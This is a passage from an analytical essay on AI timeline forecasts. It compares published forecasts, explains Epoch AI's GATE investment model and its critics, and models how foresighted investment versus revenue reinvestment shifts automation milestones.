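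Time horizons have been growing faster too. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that they double every 125 days at 80% reliability, compared with every seven months in the 50% reliability trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. If the 125-day doubling continues, AI would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in February 2029. A slowdown in compute growth can't delay that milestone if it starts afterward.

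The projected slowdown is still untested because it starts around 2028. Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's budget as fixed, so in their model more capable AI doesn't bring in revenue that buys more compute. An AI that could complete month-long tasks would presumably earn more than today's, and OpenAI could then spend more than it projected in 2025. Disappointing sales would leave it with less to spend than it projected.

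The table compares these forecasts with what has happened since.

| Source | Milestone | Funding assumption | Date or delay | Since publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | Nvidia's revenue keeps growing, but more slowly; no loop before broad automation | About 2045; 2032–2033 without a slowdown | Nvidia's annual growth rose to 103% |
| Greenblatt | AI can do all remote work | AI company revenue triples each year; no loop | Late 2029 | Revenue ran ahead of the trend |
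| You and Bye | AI revenue equals today's world economy | Revenue triples each year; loop described but not modeled | About 2032, not meant as a forecast | Anthropic's revenue kept rising through October 2026 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | AI replaces human coders at the leading lab | Compute path set in advance; revenue follows capability | Halstead: 60% likely by January 2030 | By November, the group expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 |
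| Nesov | Training compute rises another 2,000-fold after 2028 | Funding stops growing; no loop | About 2050, revised to 2045 | Spending plans approach Nesov's limit early |
| Whitfill and colleagues | AI completes month-long software tasks | OpenAI's 2025 spending projection; no loop | 4 years' delay at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% | AI progress sped up; the spending slowdown is not due until about 2028 |

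## Comparing the dates with those of a foresighted investor

Unlike those forecasts, Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, centers on an investor who knows how valuable AI will become and pays for it in advance. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and "endogenous" means the model calculates how much people invest instead of taking the amount as an input.

### How GATE decides what to invest

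In GATE, a single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, runs the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories), computing hardware, hardware research and software research. It also divides computing power between training AI and running it. The model has no companies, prices or lenders. By default, the planner knows exactly how every decision will turn out.

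The planner's goal, as Epoch AI defines it, is to make this sum as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(r − n)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, n is population growth (0.25% a year by default) and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year). The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to a household that consumes twice as much. Both r and η reduce the value of investing, because the people who benefit live later and are richer. The planner invests another dollar whenever the gain in later consumption, after both reductions, is worth more than consuming the dollar today.

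Most of the gain from automation comes near the end. GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. With GATE's default settings, the economy's effective supply of labor would be 1.7 times as large if AI did 30% of tasks, 4 times as large at 60% and 35 times as large at 90%. These figures assume that AI can do its tasks in unlimited quantities and that the number of people working on each remaining task doesn't change. A planner who knows this has reason to spend heavily while AI is still earning little.

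Full automation requires training compute of 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better algorithms. That is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025, although running the AI for longer can reduce the training requirement by a factor of about 300. Epoch AI took the 10^36.5 figure from Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report and considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible.

Adjustment costs stop the planner from buying all this compute at once. If x is the computing power added in a year as a share of what already exists, GATE's formula multiplies the normal price by

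((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

| Computing power added in a year, compared with the existing stock | Price compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The 2 in the formula is the number of years it takes to expand chip production comfortably, based on how long chip factories take to build. The exponent of 4 is a judgment by Epoch AI, which uses 2 for ordinary capital and chose a higher exponent for compute because the chip supply chain is so specialized. The resulting price increase may be too steep, since the world's AI compute has recently been growing about threefold a year, the rate in the last row, and buyers have not had to pay anything close to 39 times the normal price.

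The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so a computer starts with a guess for each year's decisions and keeps adjusting them until the planner's total stops improving. The planner makes five independent decisions a year for 160 years, or 800 in all.

Neither the paper nor the documentation gives a default year for full automation. In the model's launch announcement, Epoch AI reported that, even with conservative assumptions, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) loosely put the default date at "2040 or 2035". Epoch AI doesn't offer GATE's results as its own forecasts and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers.

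### $25 trillion in a year

GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The world's output is about $110 trillion a year, and actual AI capital spending was still only around $1 trillion a year in late 2026. The planner can't borrow this money, because the world as a whole has to build its chips out of what it produces that year. People would have to consume less and build fewer ordinary factories.

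The investor would spend so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation added that much to annual output, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward six months would break even. Much of the money would go to adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly.

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, tested whether two realistic obstacles would lower the figure. The first is that companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, because rivals can copy it. To represent this, they had the planner treat research spending as only a tenth as large. Initial investment hardly changed, probably because most of the early money goes to chips, data centers and chip factories rather than research.

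The second obstacle is doubt about how far automation can go. The planner assigned a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it eventually automating all of them. With both obstacles in place, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

Uncertainty about whether full automation is possible makes GATE's planner behave a little more like investors under a reinvestment rule. The planner holds money back until AI passes the 30% mark, which shows that full automation is possible, and then spends more freely. But it waits only for evidence about the technology, whereas a reinvestment rule would also make it wait for revenue from customers.

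Potlogea and Ho list several other reasons why actual investment might be so much lower:

- Investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually large profits.
- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical tasks that need robots.
- People may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another.
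- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They don't know which of these matters most. They count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do. Another possibility is that investors have not seriously considered full automation. The management professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, observed that venture capital firms mostly invest as if they don't believe in human-level AI or can't imagine what it would mean.

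### What the reviewers criticized

GATE's short-run results are hard to believe. By default, the model predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. When they entered the most pessimistic settings the online version allows, the model still gave 10% growth in 2030. They objected that a planning tool should at least be able to produce a future in which AI doesn't transform the economy.

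Benzell mainly criticized the planner, whose only practical role is to determine how much the world saves and invests. Benzell thinks it does this unrealistically. Governments can change national saving by running deficits or funding a crash program. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell wanted users to set the saving rate themselves. That would bring GATE closer to a reinvestment rule, although investment would depend on world output instead of AI revenue.

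Real companies would also waste compute that the planner would not, because several labs train similar models at the same time. Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by five to allow for this. That might delay automation by only about a year, because compute is growing so quickly.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, thought a planner was a reasonable starting point. In an economy with complete, competitive markets, investors pursuing their own profits would make the same choices as the planner, except that they would ignore how their research helps or harms others. Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which could shift the dates considerably. Companies racing for a monopoly might invest more than the planner would.

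Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing the paper, thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. This loop operates in GATE because automation raises output and the planner can invest more of it, but current AI earnings don't limit the planner's spending.

### A fair comparison

No published model appears to run a reinvestment rule and a foresight rule on the same technology. Comparing dates from separate models can give the absurd result that foresight delays automation. For example, if the illustration's reference run starts in August 2026, AI revenue reaches 90% of its ceiling in mid-2033, while Benzell puts GATE's full automation at 2035 or 2040.

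The difference comes from everything else in the models. GATE starts with hardware and algorithms together improving about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold in the illustration. Its pool of work includes every physical job in the world. It also counts a task as automated once AI is able to do it, whereas the illustration waits for customers to pay. To isolate the effect of funding, a modeler should:

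1. Use the same equations for the price of compute, the progress of algorithms and the response of revenue.
2. Start both runs with the same revenue, spending and recent growth.
3. Give both runs the same pool of work and the same revenue ceiling.
4. Choose the milestones before running the model, including at least one early and one late.
5. Change only the rule that sets the budget.

The comparison below applies this procedure to the illustration. Both runs start with $0.1 trillion of revenue, already growing 4.2-fold a year, and the ceiling is $20 trillion. Under the reinvestment rule, labs spend what they earned the year before. The foresighted investor spends $20 trillion a year from the first year, which is close to what GATE's planner spends at first and is the most that labs could ever spend under the reinvestment rule.

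The $20 trillion is a placeholder, since nobody has calculated the best amount for this model. Raising it to $40 trillion would move the foresighted investor's dates about six months earlier. An investor who spent only $5 trillion a year would reach half the ceiling at about the same time as under the reinvestment rule, and 90% of it later than under the rule.

### If efficiency improves by itself

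In the first version, efficiency rises 4.2-fold a year whatever anyone spends. Half the ceiling requires effective compute of about 943, in trillions of dollars' worth at starting efficiency. (This is lower than in the reference run because spending starts at only $24 billion.) The foresighted investor gets there when

20 × 4.2^t = 943, so t ≈ 2.7

Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes 81 times as much effective compute as reaching half the ceiling, and the investor reaches 90% about three years after half, at year 5.7. Under the reinvestment rule, the same milestones come at years 3.8 and 5.9, so the delay relative to the investor is 1.1 years at half the ceiling but only 0.2 years at 90%.

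| Year | Spending under the reinvestment rule ($ trillion) | Spending with foresight ($ trillion) | Share of ceiling, reinvestment | Share of ceiling, foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 2% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 8% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 20 | 26% | 56% |
| 4 | 5.3 | 20 | 57% | 72% |
| 5 | 11.4 | 20 | 80% | 84% |
| 6 | 16.0 | 20 | 91% | 92% |

The gap closes because revenue eventually pays for nearly as much compute as the investor buys. The investor spends 200 times as much as the labs could by themselves in year one, but only 1.25 times as much in year six. The extra compute bought in the early years has little effect on year six because, in the illustration, compute is rented by the year and algorithms improve at the same rate in both runs.

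As with a lower spending ratio, the delay is how long efficiency gains take to make up for the smaller budget. When labs following the reinvestment rule reach half the ceiling, they spend about $4.3 trillion a year. The foresighted investor spends 4.7 times that, and efficiency takes 1.1 years to improve 4.7-fold. At the 90% milestone, the labs spend nearly $16 trillion a year, and efficiency gains make up the difference in about two months.

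Over six years, the investor spends about $85 trillion more than the labs do under the reinvestment rule and earns only about $20 trillion more. It never makes a profit, since revenue stays below $20 trillion a year. A private investor who foresaw this would spend much less and wait for compute to get cheaper, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far ahead a real foresighted investor would be. Only a planner who also counted the benefits to customers might think the spending worthwhile.

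The illustration's unlimited supply of chips also exaggerates the investor's lead. With adjustment costs like GATE's, doubling the number of chips added in a year multiplies the cost by up to 16. The investor, who expands spending 200-fold or more from one year to the next, would lose much more to these costs than labs that expand gradually.

Starting from the reference run, in which spending begins at $0.1 trillion, moves all four dates about a year later but leaves the gaps unchanged. The gaps therefore don't depend on the assumption that growth was already steady.

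### If algorithms depend on compute

In the second version, only hardware improves by itself, at 1.4-fold a year, and algorithms improve only when labs use more compute.

This version needs just one new equation. If f is revenue as a share of its ceiling, then

change in ln(f / (1 − f)) = 0.81 × change in ln(compute)

The left side is the log odds of f, which rises steadily as revenue approaches the ceiling, even when f has little room left to rise. Compute here means raw computing power, so the 0.81 includes both the direct effect of more compute and the effect of the better algorithms that come with it.

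The value 0.81 keeps initial growth the same as before. Compute at first grows 5.9-fold a year, because budgets grow 4.2-fold and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Revenue then grows by 5.9 to the power 0.81, which is also 4.2-fold. With the revenue elasticity, β, still at 0.5, this implies that 1% more compute improves algorithms by 0.62%, so algorithms at first improve threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a stronger effect, about 0.95%. Using their figure with a β of 0.42 would give the same 0.81 and therefore the same dates.

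| Milestone | Foresight | Reinvestment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the ceiling, efficiency improves by itself | Year 2.7 | Year 3.8 | 1.1 years |
| 90% of the ceiling, efficiency improves by itself | Year 5.7 | Year 5.9 | 0.2 years |
| Half the ceiling, algorithms depend on compute | Year 1.0 | Year 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| 90% of the ceiling, algorithms depend on compute | Year 7.5 | Year 7.9 | 0.4 years |

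The foresighted investor now passes half the ceiling as soon as the money arrives, reaching 61% in year one. Compute rises almost 1,200-fold in one year, and the equation immediately turns this into an 80-fold improvement in algorithms. This is much too fast, because real researchers would need time to design experiments and learn from them. The 2.9-year gap is therefore probably too long.

The gap at half the ceiling also depends on how much labs spend at the start. If spending starts at $0.1 trillion, as in the reference run, labs grow slowly at first and have no free algorithmic progress to speed them up. They reach half the ceiling at year 7.4, compared with year 3.7 for the foresighted investor. That widens the gap to 3.7 years, but the gap at 90% of the ceiling is still about 0.4 years.

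Late in the curve, the spending gap is again small, at about 15% when the reinvestment rule reaches 90% of the ceiling. But making up for it takes about five months instead of one, because labs can rely only on hardware getting cheaper.

So funding can greatly change when AI takes over the first half of the work but hardly change when it finishes taking over the rest. A forecaster who reported only one of these milestones would mislead readers about how much foresight matters.

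### What could keep the gap open

The gap closes partly because, in the second version, the quality of algorithms depends only on the current year's compute, so labs that catch up in spending also catch up in knowledge. In reality, researchers keep what they have learned from earlier experiments. An investor who spent heavily from the start would have years of extra results by the time spending funded by revenue caught up.

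Suppose algorithms depend on all the compute labs have ever used instead of this year's compute, with the same 0.62% effect. The foresighted investor then reaches 90% at year 6.4 and the reinvestment rule at year 7.3, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.9 years. The gap would be smaller if ideas spread between labs and universities, or if old experiments became useless as methods changed.

The gap would be far larger for an industry below the stall threshold, because it would never reach the milestone under the reinvestment rule, while a foresighted investor could lend it enough to start growing. This case matters only if efficiency gains, which lower the threshold, have almost stopped or depend on spending the industry can't afford.

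A longer-lasting gap is likely if AI sellers keep little of the value they create. Competition might let them collect only $2 trillion a year from work worth $20 trillion. Labs under the reinvestment rule could then never spend more than $2 trillion a year. GATE's planner, which cares about the full benefit, might still spend $20 trillion. Running the illustration with the lower revenue ceiling gives these dates for reaching 90% of it:

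| | Planner spends $20 trillion a year | Reinvestment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves by itself | Year 2.5 | Year 4.3 | 1.8 years |
| Algorithms depend on compute | Year 1.0 | Year 6.1 | 5.1 years |

All these dates are early because today's revenue is already 5% of the lower ceiling. In both versions, the planner keeps spending at least ten times as much as the labs, so the gap can't close in the same way.

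Most of the gap in the table comes from who receives AI's benefits, rather than from foresight alone. A private investor who correctly foresaw $2 trillion of revenue would have no reason to spend $20 trillion a year. If that investor spent $2 trillion a year, the lead at 90% would fall back to 0.2 years in the first version and 0.4 in the second. Closing the gap would therefore take public funding or some other way to make the people who benefit pay.

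Physical work could also make the two rules' results diverge late in the process. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE lets AI replace workers in every task without requiring robots. Benzell and Fradkin think automating physical work would mean replacing much of the world's existing equipment. Fradkin compared this to electric cars, which are still far from replacing the whole car fleet.

If the last tasks need a robot industry that takes five years to build, the date of full automation depends on when somebody starts building it. A foresighted investor could begin in year one and finish in year six. Labs that had to wait until AI revenue passed $5 trillion could begin in year three and finish in year eight. They would reach full automation two years later, even though they had almost caught up in computing power. An early start might save less time than that, because robots designed before the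 AI that controls them could turn out to be unsuitable.

### How much more customers' response matters

The choice of funding rule usually affects the dates less than uncertainty about β does. The table repeats the first version of the comparison with β set to 0.3, the low end of the range that seemed reasonable from the labs' accounts.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | Delay from the lower β |
|---|---|---|---|
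| Half the ceiling, foresight | Year 2.7 | Year 8.2 | 5.5 years |
| Half the ceiling, reinvestment | Year 3.8 | Year 8.9 | 5.1 years |
| 90% of the ceiling, foresight | Year 5.7 | Year 13.3 | 7.6 years |
| 90% of the ceiling, reinvestment | Year 5.9 | Year 13.4 | 7.5 years |

A foresighted investor can spend earlier but can't make customers pay more for a given improvement in AI. The funding gap even shrinks slightly, to 0.7 years at half the ceiling and 0.1 years at 90% of it.

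The effect of β is even larger when algorithms depend on compute. If 1% more compute still improves algorithms by 0.62%, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the reinvestment rule's date for reaching half the ceiling from year 3.9 to about year 18, and the foresighted investor's date from year 1 to almost year 16.

These very late dates warrant caution because, with β at 0.3, the second version starts with revenue growing only 1.4-fold a year, far slower than at OpenAI or Anthropic. To believe this version, a forecaster would have to attribute most of the labs' recent growth to wider adoption and expect adoption to stop widening soon.
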